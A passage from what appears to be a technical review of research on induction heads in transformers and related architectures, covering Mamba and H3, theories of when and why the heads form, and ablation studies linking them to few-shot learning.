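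The table gives accuracy on the two tasks for two-layer models, and perplexity on web text for language models with about 125 million parameters. Perplexity is e raised to the power of the average loss, so lower is better. The last column covers hybrid models, in which two of the 12 layers use attention.

| Model | Induction task | Associative recall | Perplexity | Perplexity of hybrid |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
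| Random guessing | 5.0% | 25.0% | – | – |
| S4D (an SSM) | 35.6% | 86.0% | 24.9 | – |
| Gated State Spaces (an SSM) | 6.8% | 78.0% | 24.0 | 19.8 |
| H3 | 100% | 99.8% | 21.0 | 19.6 |
| Transformer | 100% | 100% | 20.6 | – |

H3 solved the tasks and closed most of the gap on real text, which Fu and colleagues take as evidence that the tasks measure something important. The other models' results fit that claim less well. S4D beat Gated State Spaces on both tasks but predicted text worse. Gated State Spaces scored barely above chance on the induction task, yet with two attention layers added it overtook the transformer on real text and came within 0.2 of the H3 hybrid. The rest of the network hardly needs the ability these tasks test if a few attention layers can supply it.

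Fu and colleagues also trained hybrids with up to 2.7 billion parameters. With three examples in the prompt, the largest averaged 55.5 on the SuperGLUE language tasks, compared with 51.9 for GPT-Neo, a transformer of the same size. But both scored higher with no examples (56.8 and 54.6), so the comparison is weak evidence about whether the design made the model better at learning from a prompt.

### Mamba and the limits of a fixed state

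A year later, Gu and Dao (2023), in *Mamba*, took a similar approach. Earlier SSMs update their state in the same way whatever the token. Gu and Dao noticed that such models could copy tokens after a fixed delay but struggled when irrelevant tokens separated the relevant ones by random distances, a task called selective copying. Their remedy was to let each token determine some of the numbers in its own update. For a state that is a single number, with A = −1 and B = 1, the update is

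h_t = e^(−Δ) · h_{t−1} + (1 − e^(−Δ)) · x_t

A token that sets Δ to 5 replaces more than 99% of the state, while one that sets Δ to 0.001 preserves 99.9% of it. Changing only this layer in an otherwise simple model raised accuracy on selective copying from 18.3% to 97.0%.

Gu and Dao also trained two-layer models on an induction task, using sequences of 256 tokens. Mamba then solved the task perfectly on sequences of over a million tokens. No other method worked on sequences more than twice the training length, including the attention models, which could only be tested up to 16,384 tokens because of memory limits. On tests using real text, with no examples in the prompt, a Mamba model with 2.8 billion parameters averaged 63.3%, compared with 59.1% for Pythia, a transformer of the same size, and 61.7% for a Pythia model more than twice as large.

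Mamba's design did not depend on the induction circuit. Gu and Dao use "induction heads", originally the name of a mechanism, as the name of a test, which they call "a simple task". Their solution has no counterpart to the circuit's previous-token head and key matching. They also motivate selection, Mamba's central idea, at least as much by selective copying as by induction heads, and selective copying descends from a 2016 copying task.

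The test is also much easier for a recurrent model than what induction heads do in a transformer. Gu and Dao's vocabulary had 16 tokens, so a model could store which token last followed each one in only 16 × 4 = 64 bits, however long the sequence. To repeat a passage of 2,048 random tokens from a vocabulary of 50,257, a model has to store about 32,000 bits, and twice as many if the passage is twice as long. A fixed-size state must eventually run out of room. Attention avoids this because, as Gu and Dao put it, it does not compress the context at all, which is also why it needs so much memory and computation.

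Researchers continued to study this weakness. *Zoology* (2023) studies how to measure and improve recall in efficient language models, and *Achilles' Heel of Mamba* (2025) uses synthetic data to demonstrate "essential difficulties" of the Mamba architecture. A hybrid is a natural compromise, since its attention layers can look up exact tokens while its recurrent layers do the rest with less computation. The 2022 results for H3 had already suggested this approach.

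### Building the head in

Zisman, Nikulin and colleagues (2024), in *N-Gram Induction Heads for In-Context RL*, put the attention pattern of an induction head directly into a transformer for reinforcement learning, in which an agent learns by trial and error from rewards. They started from Algorithm Distillation, a method that trains a transformer on the records of many conventional agents, each of which gradually learned a different task. Given a new task, the transformer should then improve from one attempt to the next by using the earlier attempts in its context, with no change to its weights. Success is measured by the reward collected, not by few-shot accuracy or the token-loss difference.

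The method needs a lot of data and careful tuning. Zisman and colleagues added a layer, designed by Akyürek and colleagues, whose attention weights follow a fixed rule. Position i attends to position j if the n items ending at i are the same as the n items just before j:

A_ij ∝ 1 if x_{i−k} = x_{j−k−1} for every k from 0 to n − 1, and 0 otherwise

(The paper runs k from 1 to n, which numbers both positions one later.) With n = 1, this is the induction pattern. In J R M J S J, the last J gives half its attention to R and half to S. With n = 2, the two most recent items must both match. The model no longer has to learn where to attend, but training still determines what the layer does with the information it retrieves.

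In the simplest test, an agent moves around a 9-by-9 grid and earns a reward for each step it spends on a hidden goal square. Zisman and colleagues tried training settings at random. With 1,000 training records, they needed just over 20 attempts to find a near-optimal model with their method, and more than 400 with the standard one. When the training data covered only 10 different goals, neither method produced a model that could find new ones.

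In a harder task, where the agent must find a hidden key and then a hidden door, Zisman and colleagues report matching the published results of Algorithm Distillation with 27 times less data (7.5 million steps instead of 204.8 million). This factor probably overstates the saving, because the original researchers were not trying to minimize data. In a direct comparison, the new method performed about as well with 128 training goals as Algorithm Distillation did with 512.

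The layer also worked in a 3D environment, where two views of the same place are rarely identical. A separate network converted each image into a 4-by-4 grid of codes, and two images counted as a match if all 16 codes agreed. The model scored 0.52 without the layer and between 0.67 and 0.76 with working versions of it. When the researchers shuffled the attention matrix so that the layer retrieved the wrong moments, the model scored only 0.51, so the gain came from retrieving the right moments and not merely from having an extra layer. Matching on one item did about as well (0.74) as matching on up to three (0.76).

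This design used knowledge of the circuit, since someone had to write the head's attention rule into the model. But it used only half of what Elhage and colleagues had found, because the rule compares items directly and the layer works without a previous-token head or K-composition. A programmer who didn't know about induction heads could also have thought of looking up what happened last time, since statistical language models had used n-grams for decades. The models were small, at 20 million parameters, and the environments were simple.

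### Training on copying

Changing the training data would be easier still. If induction heads are useful, extra practice at copying early in training might help a model. Sabry and Belz (2025) tested this in *Induction Signatures Are Not Enough*, using a method called Bi-Induct.

They inserted short snippets of random tokens into ordinary text from the Pile, a large public dataset. Each snippet contained 20 tokens, a space, and the same 20 tokens again, much like the sequences researchers use to find induction heads. In a second version, the repeat ran backwards, and in a third, a coin toss decided the direction each time. The probability of inserting a snippet before a given piece of natural text was

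m(t) = m_0 · (1 − t/T)

where t is the amount of natural text so far and T the amount planned for the whole run. Sabry and Belz set m_0 to 50%, so the probability fell steadily from one half to zero and averaged one quarter. About one item in five in the training stream was then a snippet.

They trained models with 0.13, 0.5 and 1 billion parameters, three times each. At each size, every version trained for the same number of steps on the same number of tokens, so the snippets replaced some natural text. Otherwise, a model that also trained on snippets might have done better simply because it trained for longer.

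The snippets had the intended effect on the smaller models. Induction heads appeared two or three layers earlier in the network than in models trained on natural text alone, and slightly more heads showed the behaviour. At 1 billion parameters the effect reversed. Of the heads with the highest prefix-matching score in each layer, 12 showed some induction in the model trained on natural text and only 6 in the one trained on forward copying. Sabry and Belz write in their abstract that Bi-Induct "reliably increases induction-head activity", but this is true only of the two smaller sizes. Training on backward copying produced hardly any backward-copying heads at any size.

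Sabry and Belz measured few-shot accuracy on 14 standard benchmarks and 19 simple tasks from research on function vectors, such as capitalising a word or choosing the first item in a list. They then removed the heads with the highest prefix-matching scores and retested the models on the simple tasks. The table shows the results for the largest models. The effect of removing heads is given as a percentage of each model's own score.

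| Training data | Standard benchmarks | Simple tasks | Perplexity | Induction heads removed | Random heads removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Natural text only | 24.2 | 20.0 | 14.1 | −19.5% | −4.0% |
| With forward copying | 23.9 | 15.2 | 14.9 | −14.5% | −2.6% |
| With backward copying | 23.6 | 14.7 | 14.9 | −12.9% | +0.7% |
| With both | 24.3 | 14.9 | 14.9 | −8.7% | −4.0% |

The models scored about the same on the standard benchmarks, probably because the benchmarks were too hard for them. The natural-text models improved only from 22.7 to 24.2 as they grew almost eightfold, and they scored close to chance on several of the tests. The models differed more on the simple tasks. The natural-text model chose the first of three items correctly 69.4% of the time, while the model that had practised forward copying managed only 52.4%, even though the answer could be copied from the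 prompt.

The snippets also made every model worse at predicting ordinary text. In the smallest models, perplexity rose from 21.8 to about 26. Sabry and Belz acknowledge that some of this harm may have occurred because the snippets replaced natural text in training, so the experiment doesn't show that training on copying is harmful in itself.

Their main conclusion distinguishes a circuit that is present from one that is "load-bearing". A circuit is present if its heads score well on a test such as prefix matching, and load-bearing if the model performs worse without it. At all three sizes, removing the heads harmed the models trained on natural text the most. Sabry and Belz infer that training on natural text makes a model rely on a few induction heads, while training on the snippets produces more redundant ones, perhaps because they form early and remain as backups.

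The distinction is sound, but the evidence for this explanation is weaker than it looks. The researchers describe the ablation as removing the top 2% of heads in each layer, with a minimum of one. No layer had more than 24 heads, so in practice they removed one head per layer, or between 4 and 8% of the total. In the largest models, this removed 12 heads with some induction behaviour from the natural-text model and 6 from the forward-copying model, so the larger drop in the natural-text model is unsurprising. The difference in head numbers can't be the whole explanation, since it was reversed in the smallest models. A small drop could also mean that other heads took over or that the model had never used the removed heads much, and removing one head per layer can't distinguish between the two.

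Bi-Induct required no knowledge of the circuit beyond the behavioural test, and in a sense it trained models on the test itself. Many studies use prefix-matching scores to decide whether a model has induction heads, but Bi-Induct's results show that researchers can raise these scores without making the model any better at the tasks that induction heads supposedly help with.

### Weakening induction heads to stop repetition

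Language models sometimes get stuck repeating a phrase. Induction heads may explain this, because each repetition gives them another match to attend to. Suppose each match has an attention score of 4 and 500 other positions have a score of 0. One match then gets about 10% of the attention, but ten matches together get 52%, so the model becomes more likely to repeat the phrase again. In 2025, Wang and colleagues, whose work Sabry and Belz cite, attributed the problem to over-dominant induction heads and proposed restraining them.

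Doan, Hiraoka and Inui (2025), in *Understanding and Controlling Repetition Neurons and Induction Heads in In-Context Learning*, examined how weakening these heads would harm a model's performance. They ranked all 1,024 heads in Llama-3.1-8B by prefix-matching score and removed the highest-scoring ones by setting their attention weights to zero. Then they gave the model ten examples of a pattern and asked it to classify new cases. In one task, "XHXH" fits the pattern and "ZEWF" doesn't. In another, the pattern is a fruit followed by an animal.

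Removing one head made little difference, but removing three or more cut the share of pattern cases that the model recognised by 75.4 to 76.7% on the letter tasks and by 53.1 to 63.2% on the word tasks. On the letter tasks, the model at first became better at recognising cases without a pattern, so part of the drop may come from a new bias towards the other label. As the researchers removed more heads, this improvement faded and the output became garbled. Llama-2-13B behaved similarly, while Qwen2.5-7B deteriorated more smoothly.

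An induction head is a poor place to intervene against unwanted repetition, because it uses the same operation to follow patterns in the prompt. Doan and colleagues looked for an alternative among the model's 458,752 MLP neurons. They took texts in which the model had begun to repeat itself and compared each neuron's average activation over the 30 tokens before the repetition started with its average over the next 30. They called the neurons whose activation rose most "repetition neurons".

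Switching off the repetition neurons in the last fifth of the layers reduced pattern recognition by up to 60%, nearly as much as removing induction heads did. Switching off those in the middle layers reduced repetition and only slightly reduced recognition, so Doan and colleagues recommend this method. Knowledge of induction heads made them an obvious target and helps explain the side effects, but researchers found the better method by comparing activations, which did not require knowing how the heads work.

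## 2022 to 2026: Theories of why and when induction heads form

Theorists began studying induction heads after others had found them, so showing that a transformer can contain one gives a theory little support. Predicting something that nobody had yet looked for gives it more, especially if the prediction holds in models trained on ordinary text. Most of this work uses artificial data, such as random symbols or images paired with labels. The main exceptions are a formula for when induction heads form and a study of the geometry of a small language model's loss during training.

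### How large a single layer would have to be

Elhage and colleagues' argument for two layers left open whether many heads in one layer could follow the induction rule together. In *One-layer transformers fail to solve the induction heads task*, Sanford, Hsu and Telgarsky (2024) proved that the layer would have to be very large. For a layer with h heads, vectors of m numbers and p bits of precision per number, the product hmp must grow at least in proportion to the length of the text. With two layers, h and m can stay fixed while p grows only with the logarithm of the length.

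The proof relies on a game. Alice has a string of k bits, and Bob wants to know one of them, but Alice doesn't know which. She may send him a single message. It must contain at least k bits, because otherwise two different strings would produce the same message and Bob would sometimes be wrong. Sanford and colleagues show that a small one-layer transformer that followed the induction rule would let Alice send less:

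1. Put Alice's bits in every second position of a sequence. Bob puts "?" before the bit he wants and 0 before each of the others, and the sequence ends with another "?". If Alice has 1, 0, 1 and Bob wants the second bit, the sequence is 0 1 ? 0 0 1 ?. The induction rule gives the token that followed the earlier "?", which is the bit Bob wants.
2. In a single layer, the key and value at each position depend only on that position and its own token. Alice can therefore calculate her positions' contribution to each head's average without knowing where Bob put his "?".
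3. For each head, she sends Bob the weighted average of her values and their total weight. He adds the contribution from his own positions and works out the model's answer.
4. Her message is at most a constant times hmp bits long. Since it must contain at least k bits, hmp must grow in proportion to k, which is about half the length of the sequence.

Step 2 fails with a second layer because a previous-token head can combine Bob's "?" with Alice's next bit before the induction head computes its keys. Smeared keys also avoid the limit because each key then depends on two tokens.

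The result has limited relevance to real models. For a layer with 12 heads, vectors of 768 numbers and 16-bit precision, the product of the three numbers is about 147,000, so the theorem doesn't rule out induction in such a layer on texts of a few thousand tokens. Experiments are better evidence that one-layer models fail in practice. In 2023, for instance, Bietti and colleagues had already found them hard to train on an induction task. *The Transformer Cookbook* (2025) cites a similar limit for checking whether brackets are correctly nested.

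### Learning to count

An induction head that finds several matches has to combine them. In *The Evolution of Statistical Induction Heads*, Edelman, Edelman and colleagues (2024) studied this with Markov chains, random sequences in which the probability of each token depends only on the token before. Their sequences usually had two or three possible tokens. They drew new probabilities for every training sequence, so a model could not memorise them and had to estimate them from the sequence.

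Take the sequence a b a b a a b a. A model could predict the next token in three ways:

| Strategy | Probability of a | Probability of b |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Uniform: treat all tokens as equally likely | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Unigram: count how often each token has occurred | 5/8 | 3/8 |
| Bigram: count what has followed the current token | 1/4 | 3/4 |

The bigram estimate is count(i→j)/count(i). Here i is a, which another token has followed four times, and three of those times it was b. A two-layer circuit can calculate this without any separate counting mechanism. The previous-token head marks the four positions that come after an a. The induction head divides its attention equally among them, and averaging their tokens gives 3/4 for b. Edelman and colleagues call this a statistical induction head. (The best estimate for their data adds one to the count of each possible outcome, which gives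 b a probability of 4/6.)

Two-layer attention-only transformers moved quickly from uniform to unigram predictions, improved only slightly for a long time, and then switched abruptly to bigram predictions as the induction head formed. One-layer models never switched to bigram predictions.

To find out why, Edelman and colleagues analysed a simpler model with one set of weights for how far back to look and another for which tokens match. They showed that the first step of training already pushes the matching weights towards the right solution. The look-back weights get no useful signal until matching begins to work, and until then they bias the model towards the unigram solution.

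Besides explaining the plateau, which researchers had already seen, the analysis made a new prediction. Partway through training, the first layer should attend more to tokens an odd number of positions back, even though only looking back by one is useful. Roughly, this is because some two-token chains tend to repeat and others to alternate. Looking back three tokens gives the same kind of evidence as looking back one in both types of chain. Looking back two gives the opposite evidence in an alternating chain, so its benefits cancel out over many sequences. Edelman and colleagues observed this odd-even pattern in real transformers shortly before the induction head formed.

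They also found that the unigram solution probably delays the bigram solution. Transformers trained on chains where unigram counts are useless learned the bigram solution faster, even when tested on the original kind of chain. *How Transformers Get Rich* (2024) derives a similar course of training, in which a model partly learns 4-gram statistics and plateaus before the induction head emerges.

*Markov Chain Estimation with In-Context Learning* (2025) objects that Edelman and colleagues assumed unlimited training data and did not test how well the model performs when the distribution of chains changes. The data assumption matters because a model that sees the same chains repeatedly can memorise them. Edelman and colleagues leave open how far their findings extend to natural language.

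### What kind of data rewards copying

A model can predict much of ordinary text from facts stored in its weights, so such text does not force it to learn from context. In *Data Distributional Properties Drive Emergent In-Context Learning in Transformers*, Chan, Santoro and colleagues (2022) asked which properties of text encourage in-context learning, by which they mean few-shot accuracy. They used Omniglot, a collection of handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each training sequence contained eight images with their labels, then a ninth image for the model to label. A character kept the same label throughout training, so a model could either memorise the label or look for it in the sequence.

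Some sequences were "bursty", meaning that the character the model had to label appeared three times among the eight examples. Text is also bursty, because a rare name often recurs several times in one article. To test for in-context learning, the researchers gave new labels to characters the model had never seen. Models did better on this test when more of their training sequences were bursty. They also did better when trained on 1,600 characters rather than 100, with several possible labels per character, and with more variation between images of the same character. Each of these conditions makes it harder to memorise labels or more useful to look back at the earlier examples.

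In most of the experiments, models that got better at using the context got worse at remembering labels. Models had both abilities when a few characters were very common and most were rare, with frequencies similar to those of words in natural languages. Recurrent networks of the same size, trained on the same data, did not learn to use the context. Chan and colleagues didn't examine attention heads, so their results concern only the behaviour that induction heads might support.

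Aoyama and colleagues measured the heads directly. They generated training text from the word-pair statistics of English web pages, varied the frequency and reliability of repeated pairs, and trained 60 small models. Frequency is the share of positions where a token A reappears after an earlier A was followed by another token B. Reliability is how often B follows A again.

Reliability mattered more. With a frequency of 0.1, induction heads formed at any reliability of 0.3 or above. With a reliability of 0.1, they never formed, even at a frequency of 0.9. A frequency of 0.1 with a reliability of 0.9 produces exactly as many completed repeats as the reverse, but in the reverse case copying would be wrong nine times out of ten. The researchers fitted a boundary above which heads should form:

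reliability = 0.156 × frequency^(−0.378)

This gives a required reliability of 0.89 at a frequency of 0.01 and 0.37 at 0.1. The second figure is a little too high, since 0.3 was enough in the experiment. In another experiment with fully artificial text, word-like frequencies and groups of similar tokens mattered only near the boundary.

### Predicting when the heads will appear

Aoyama and colleagues also trained models on English web text and recorded when the highest prefix-matching score in each model began to rise. Their formula for the number of updates to the weights before this happens is

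U = 574,000 / (B^0.37 × C^0.62)

where B is the number of texts per update and C is the length of each text in tokens. With 16 texts of 1,024 tokens, it predicts that the heads will start to form after about 2,800 updates, or 46 million tokens. Doubling the number of texts per update reduces the number of updates by 23% but increases the number of tokens by 55%.

This is one of the few results in this literature that an engineer could use before training a model on real text. The researchers trained models of up to 350 million parameters and report that the formula also holds for Pythia models of up to 7 billion. The predicted and observed token counts have a correlation of 0.986, but the researchers fitted the formula to these data rather than testing it on new runs. Some of the correlation is also automatic, because both token counts are a number of updates multiplied by the same B and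 C, which vary greatly between runs.

The formula is a fitted regression, so it does not explain why the exponents have the values they do. Earlier formation is not always better. As the researchers increased the number of texts per update, the heads formed earlier, but the final loss improved only up to 64 texts and then got worse. The amount of repetition in natural text affected how quickly the heads strengthened but not when they began to form. Longer contexts may have a different effect on other tasks. Zucchet and colleagues, whom Aoyama and colleagues cite, found that longer contexts delayed learning on an associative recall task, perhaps because they make the right token harder to find.

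### Why the change is abrupt

A common explanation for the sudden change is that neither a previous-token head nor an induction head is much use without the other. Singh, Moskovitz and colleagues (2024) tested this in *What needs to go right for an induction head?* by controlling parts of a network during training. They call the method clamping and compare it to optogenetics, in which neuroscientists use light to control particular neurons. Ablation removes a component, whereas clamping supplies it in finished form from the start of training, so researchers can see how fast the rest of the network learns.

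Researchers trained two-layer attention-only models on Omniglot sequences containing two labelled characters and a third to classify. The labels were random in every sequence, so memorising them didn't help. At first the models learned only to choose between the two labels in the sequence, which gave 50% accuracy. Then accuracy rose suddenly to 99.99%.

Singh and colleagues concluded that three processes have to develop together:

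- The first layer attends to the previous token and copies it forward.
- The second-layer head matches its query against the copied information.
- The same head copies the label it finds to the output.

A toy model shows why this could produce a jump. Suppose a network must make the product of three numbers, a × b × c, equal to 1. With a loss of ½(1 − abc)², training changes a at a rate proportional to (1 − abc) × bc. If all three start at 0.1, that rate is about 0.01. If a is 0.1 but b and c are already 1, it is 0.9, about 90 times as fast. Learning is slow while all three are small, then accelerates because growth in each number speeds up learning in the other two.

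The network behaved in much the same way. The sudden change took about 200,000 training steps without clamping and about 75,000 when the researchers supplied the whole first-layer computation. When only the copying of labels remained to be learned, the loss fell smoothly with no plateau. Supplying the right first-layer attention pattern alone hardly helped, so the usual explanation, that the delay comes from waiting for a previous-token head to form, is incomplete.

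Clamping also showed why different changes to the data delay learning. The model took longer to learn matching when it had more characters to distinguish, and longer to learn copying when there were more possible labels, but neither change slowed the other step. Singh and colleagues suggest that a larger vocabulary might therefore delay induction heads in language models, but they did not test this on text.

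The trained model had more induction heads than it needed. Removing its strongest one lowered accuracy by about 1%, and keeping only that one gave 98% accuracy. Models trained with a single second-layer head still learned the task, but more slowly. The extra heads therefore seem to speed up training, an effect that can't be found just by removing heads from the finished model.

Lavie, Fischer and colleagues (2026) found in *Phase Transitions in Attention* that learning to copy the previous token can be abrupt even when no induction head uses the result. They trained a one-layer network on sequences of random tokens to output the previous token at every position. Their theory describes which attention pattern is most probable given the training examples and the range of weights the network could have. They simplify the pattern to a mixture of attending equally to every token and attending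 only to the previous token.

With ordinary softmax attention, each component corresponds to a separate valley in the landscape of possible solutions. More training examples deepen the valley for copying, and at around 300 examples it becomes the deeper of the two, so the best solution jumps to it. With linear attention, which omits the softmax, the theory predicts that the network first learns to attend equally to every token and then shifts gradually towards the previous token. Both predictions agreed with experiments, including some with standard training.

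This adds to Singh and colleagues' explanation. In their clamping experiments, learning was smooth when only copying remained to be learned and nearly smooth when only matching did, but they did not isolate the previous-token step. If that step is abrupt by itself, interaction between the parts isn't the only cause of the jump. But Lavie and colleagues' jump occurs as the amount of data increases, not during a single training run, and their task is much simpler than predicting text. They predict that transformers with linear attention should change less sharply. Testing this would require training such a transformer and watching its heads form.

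### An instrument from theory

Singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, also describes sudden moves between solutions. It gave researchers a new quantity to measure, the local learning coefficient, which describes how freely the weights can vary near a solution without increasing the loss. If V(ε) is the volume of nearby weights whose loss is within ε of the minimum, then for small ε, ignoring a logarithmic factor,

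V(ε) ∝ ε^λ

and λ is the coefficient. For a single weight w with loss w², the loss stays within ε as long as w is between −√ε and √ε, so λ is 1/2. If the loss is w⁴, the valley is flatter and λ is 1/4. A lower coefficient means that more of the possible changes to the weights make no difference.

In Bayesian statistics, the preferred solution is approximately the one with the lowest value of

n × loss + λ × log n

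where n is the number of examples. Suppose a more complicated solution has a loss 0.01 lower than a simple one, but a coefficient 10 higher. With fewer than about 9,100 examples, the formula prefers the simple solution. Above that number, it prefers the complicated one, and the switch is sudden even though n grows steadily.

Hoogland, Wang and colleagues (2024), in *Loss Landscape Degeneracy Drives Stagewise Development in Transformers*, estimated the coefficient throughout the training of a two-layer attention-only language model with about 3 million parameters. They repeatedly made small random changes to the weights, biased toward low loss, and measured how much the average loss rose. They then divided training into stages wherever the coefficient briefly stopped changing, without using attention patterns to choose the boundaries.

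The five stages matched changes the researchers could identify by other means. The model first learned which tokens commonly follow each other (bigrams), then longer common phrases. Previous-token heads formed in the third stage and induction heads in the fourth, when the model's use of context also improved. In the fifth stage, training converged. Runs with different random starting points divided into similar stages. The order resembles that of Edelman and colleagues' stages, but the bigrams here are facts about English stored in the weights, not counts from the current text.

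The training text came from the Pile, so this result does concern natural language, although the model was tiny. The tool also came from a theory, which is unusual. Hoogland and colleagues could use the coefficient to locate when the heads formed without searching for repeated tokens, but they needed measures designed for known heads to identify what had formed. *Differentiation and Specialization of Attention Heads via the Refined Local Learning Coefficient* (2024) applies the measurement to individual heads in the same kind of model.

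The theory also applies less directly than the measurements might suggest. The formula describes Bayesian inference, whereas ordinary training follows a single path through the space of weights. The coefficient is strictly defined only at a minimum of the loss, which a model has not reached partway through training. Hoogland and colleagues acknowledge both problems and call their evidence preliminary.

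### Partial matches and the start token

When a model predicts by exact counting and searches for several tokens in a row, it may find only one match or none, and a raw count would then give every continuation it has not seen a probability of zero. Older language models had the same problem and avoided it by smoothing their counts and falling back on shorter matches. D'Angelo, Yüksel and colleagues (2026) show in *Induction Heads Interpolate N-Grams* that an induction circuit can do both.

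Suppose the next token depends on the last two. In their construction, one first-layer head copies the token one position back and another copies the token two back. A second-layer head then weights each earlier position by how many of the two tokens match. If each match adds 2 to the score, a position that matches both gets a weight of e⁴, or about 55, and one that matches only one gets e², or about 7.4. If one full match is followed by R and ten partial matches are followed by S, R gets a probability of only 0.42. If each match adds 5 instead, R gets 0.94. The larger the score per match, the less the circuit relies on partial matches.

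The special token at the start of a text provides the other form of smoothing. Elhage and colleagues had seen induction heads attend to it when nothing matched. In D'Angelo and colleagues' account, this attention spreads some probability evenly over the vocabulary, as if the model had already seen each token a few times. In the sequence a b a b a a b a, the final a matches four earlier ones, three of which are followed by b. If the start token gets as much weight as two matches, the probability of b is (3 + 1)/(4 + 2), which is the best estimate in Edelman and colleagues' setting.

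Both behaviors were already known from real models. For example, Redwood's account of an induction head improved when it included matching on more than one token. The new contribution is an explanation for these behaviors and a prediction of when each should appear. As predicted, models trained without a start token relied on partial matches, and models trained with one used it for smoothing. When shorter matches also carried useful information, models used both methods. D'Angelo and colleagues confirmed these results in both standard and simplified transformers, but only on Markov chains.

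Their construction needs a first-layer head for each token it matches. *Transformers on Markov Data* (2024) shows that, under an additional assumption, a two-layer attention-only model with one head per layer can't match on four or more preceding tokens. In Edelman and colleagues' experiments, models with one head per layer also failed to use two preceding tokens.

The task is harder when the model must infer which earlier token matters. *Selective Induction Heads* studies sequences in which the next token depends on the token a certain distance back, and that distance changes with the context. The paper constructs a three-layer transformer that first infers the distance and then copies the corresponding token, and it finds that trained attention-only transformers learn this mechanism.

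D'Angelo and Flammarion (2026), in *Transformers Learn Latent Mixture Models In-Context via Mirror Descent*, extend the problem to sequences that mix several distances in unknown proportions. Their three-layer construction divides credit for each token in the text among the earlier tokens that could have produced it. If the token's probability was 0.6 based on the token one back and 0.2 based on the token two back, the first gets three quarters of the credit. Adding up the credit and applying softmax gives an estimate of the proportions. This is equivalent to one step of mirror descent, a standard method for adjusting a set of probabilities. Transformers trained from scratch learned attention patterns and predictions close to those of the construction.

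These circuits go well beyond the original induction rule, but they show what transformers learn when a task requires it. Neither project tested whether language models contain them.

### When the model recognises instead of counting

In theories built on Markov chains, each sequence usually has new transition probabilities. In *Distinct mechanisms underlying in-context learning in transformers*, Gibson, Cui and Reddy (2026) instead drew training sequences from a fixed set of K chains. The model could still count transitions in each sequence, but it could also identify which of the K chains had produced the sequence and use the probabilities stored in its weights. Identifying the chain allows good predictions from a shorter sequence, but it fails on chains outside the set.

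Gibson and colleagues used two-layer transformers with MLP blocks and chains of ten states. They removed connections one at a time and found a separate circuit for each of four methods:

| | Uses the frequencies of single states | Uses transitions between states |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Estimates from the sequence | Averages over all the states seen so far | Induction head |
| Recognises a training chain | Averages the states, then recalls a chain's probabilities | Collects information about pairs of states, summarises it and recalls a chain's probabilities |

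Every model began by estimating from single states. Models trained on few chains then learned to recognise those chains, while models trained on more switched abruptly to an induction head. The number of chains did not affect when the induction head formed, and Gibson and colleagues conclude that the outcome depends on which circuit develops first.

There also appears to be a second, higher threshold. Between the two, the model forms an induction head and generalises to new chains for a while, then loses this ability as it learns to recognise the training chains. This period of generalisation lasts longer as the number of chains approaches the upper threshold. Above it, the model seems unable to store the chains reliably and keeps using the induction head. This may explain why in-context learning sometimes fades with long training, as it did in some of Chan and colleagues' models.

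The theory also predicted how the time an induction head takes to form depends on sequence length, and an experiment with a standard transformer confirmed the relationship. As with the other work on Markov chains, Gibson and colleagues did not test this prediction on text.

Brown and colleagues did not settle whether GPT-3 learns a task from its prompt or recognises one from training. These small models do both, through different circuits. When a model recognises a chain from training, it adapts its predictions to the context without an induction head.

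## 2023 to 2026: Function vector heads and the revised account of in-context learning

Large language models may respond to few-shot prompts as Gibson and colleagues' small models responded to familiar chains, by recognising something learned in training. To complete "hot: cold, tall: short, early:", a model that has already learned the opposite of "early" only has to identify the task as giving antonyms.

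Olsson and colleagues' evidence has little bearing on few-shot prompts, because they measured the token-loss difference and removed heads only from models with six layers or fewer. Researchers who then studied few-shot accuracy in larger models at first concluded that induction heads were essential to it. Later work attributed much of that accuracy to a different kind of attention head, the function vector head.

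### Pruning a model with 66 billion parameters

Bansal, Gopalakrishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking the Role of Scale for In-Context Learning*, asked how many of its 4,608 attention heads OPT-66B, an open model from Meta, really needs. They used 14 standard tests, many of them about question answering or common sense, with zero, one or five examples in the prompt. Removing each head in turn would have taken too many runs, so they estimated a head's importance from gradients:

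importance of h = average of |a_h · ∂L/∂a_h|

Here a_h is the head's output and L is the loss on the correct answer. They then removed heads in batches of 10%, starting with the least important. Average accuracy hardly changed until about 70% of the heads were gone.

Bansal and colleagues also scored every head for prefix matching and copying on repeated random tokens. A small set of heads did well on both and overlapped to varying degrees with the heads that mattered for the tests. They took the overlap as support for Olsson and colleagues' account. This support is fairly weak because they never removed the induction heads as a group. Some heads were also important with or without examples in the prompt, so they may help the model answer questions in general rather than learn from examples.

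### Removing 1% of the heads

Crosbie and Shutova (2024) ran a more direct test in *Induction Heads as an Essential Mechanism for Pattern Matching in In-context Learning*. They ranked the heads of two open models, Llama-3-8B and InternLM2-20B, by prefix-matching score. They then replaced the output of each head in the top 1% (about ten heads in Llama-3-8B) or 3% with its average over ordinary English text. As a control, they did the same to randomly chosen heads in the same layers.

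Their main tasks were the pattern tasks that Doan and colleagues later used, with sequences that fit the pattern labeled "Foo" and the rest labeled "Bar". The table shows Llama-3-8B's accuracy with ten examples. Guessing would give 50%.

| Pattern | Full model | Top 1% removed | Random 1% removed | Top 3% removed | Random 3% removed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Repetition (XHXH) | 91.3% | 59.7% | 85.9% | 51.5% | 79.7% |
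| Recursion (VDDD) | 91.5% | 67.9% | 86.5% | 52.9% | 84.6% |
| Centre-embedding (XBVBX) | 80.4% | 53.0% | 74.6% | 50.7% | 71.5% |
| A fruit, then an animal | 99.4% | 96.2% | 99.3% | 69.4% | 98.3% |

The largest drop from removing 1% of the heads was 31.6 percentage points, on the repetition task. InternLM2-20B lost 14.7 points on the same task. In the word-pair prompts, no example shared a word with the new case, so "mango monkey" never appeared before "mango shark". The model therefore had to match categories, which is closer to Olsson and colleagues' fuzzy rule than to literal copying.

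Crosbie and Shutova also used ordinary language tests and measured how much a model gained from having ten examples instead of none. On a test of whether a sentence is subjective, removing induction heads that made up 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads cut this gain by 63.8%, while removing random heads cut it by 11.8%. On a sentiment test, removing induction heads cut the gain by 113%, so the model did worse with examples than without. A hate-speech test was the exception, showing no clear difference between removing induction heads and removing random ones.

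In another experiment, they left the heads in place but blocked the attention pattern that induction would produce. For instance, the last colon in the prompt could not attend to the labels that followed earlier colons. On the repetition task, blocking this pattern in 1% of Llama-3-8B's heads lowered accuracy to 65.3%, nearly as far as removing the heads did. InternLM2-20B did slightly worse with the pattern blocked than with the heads removed.

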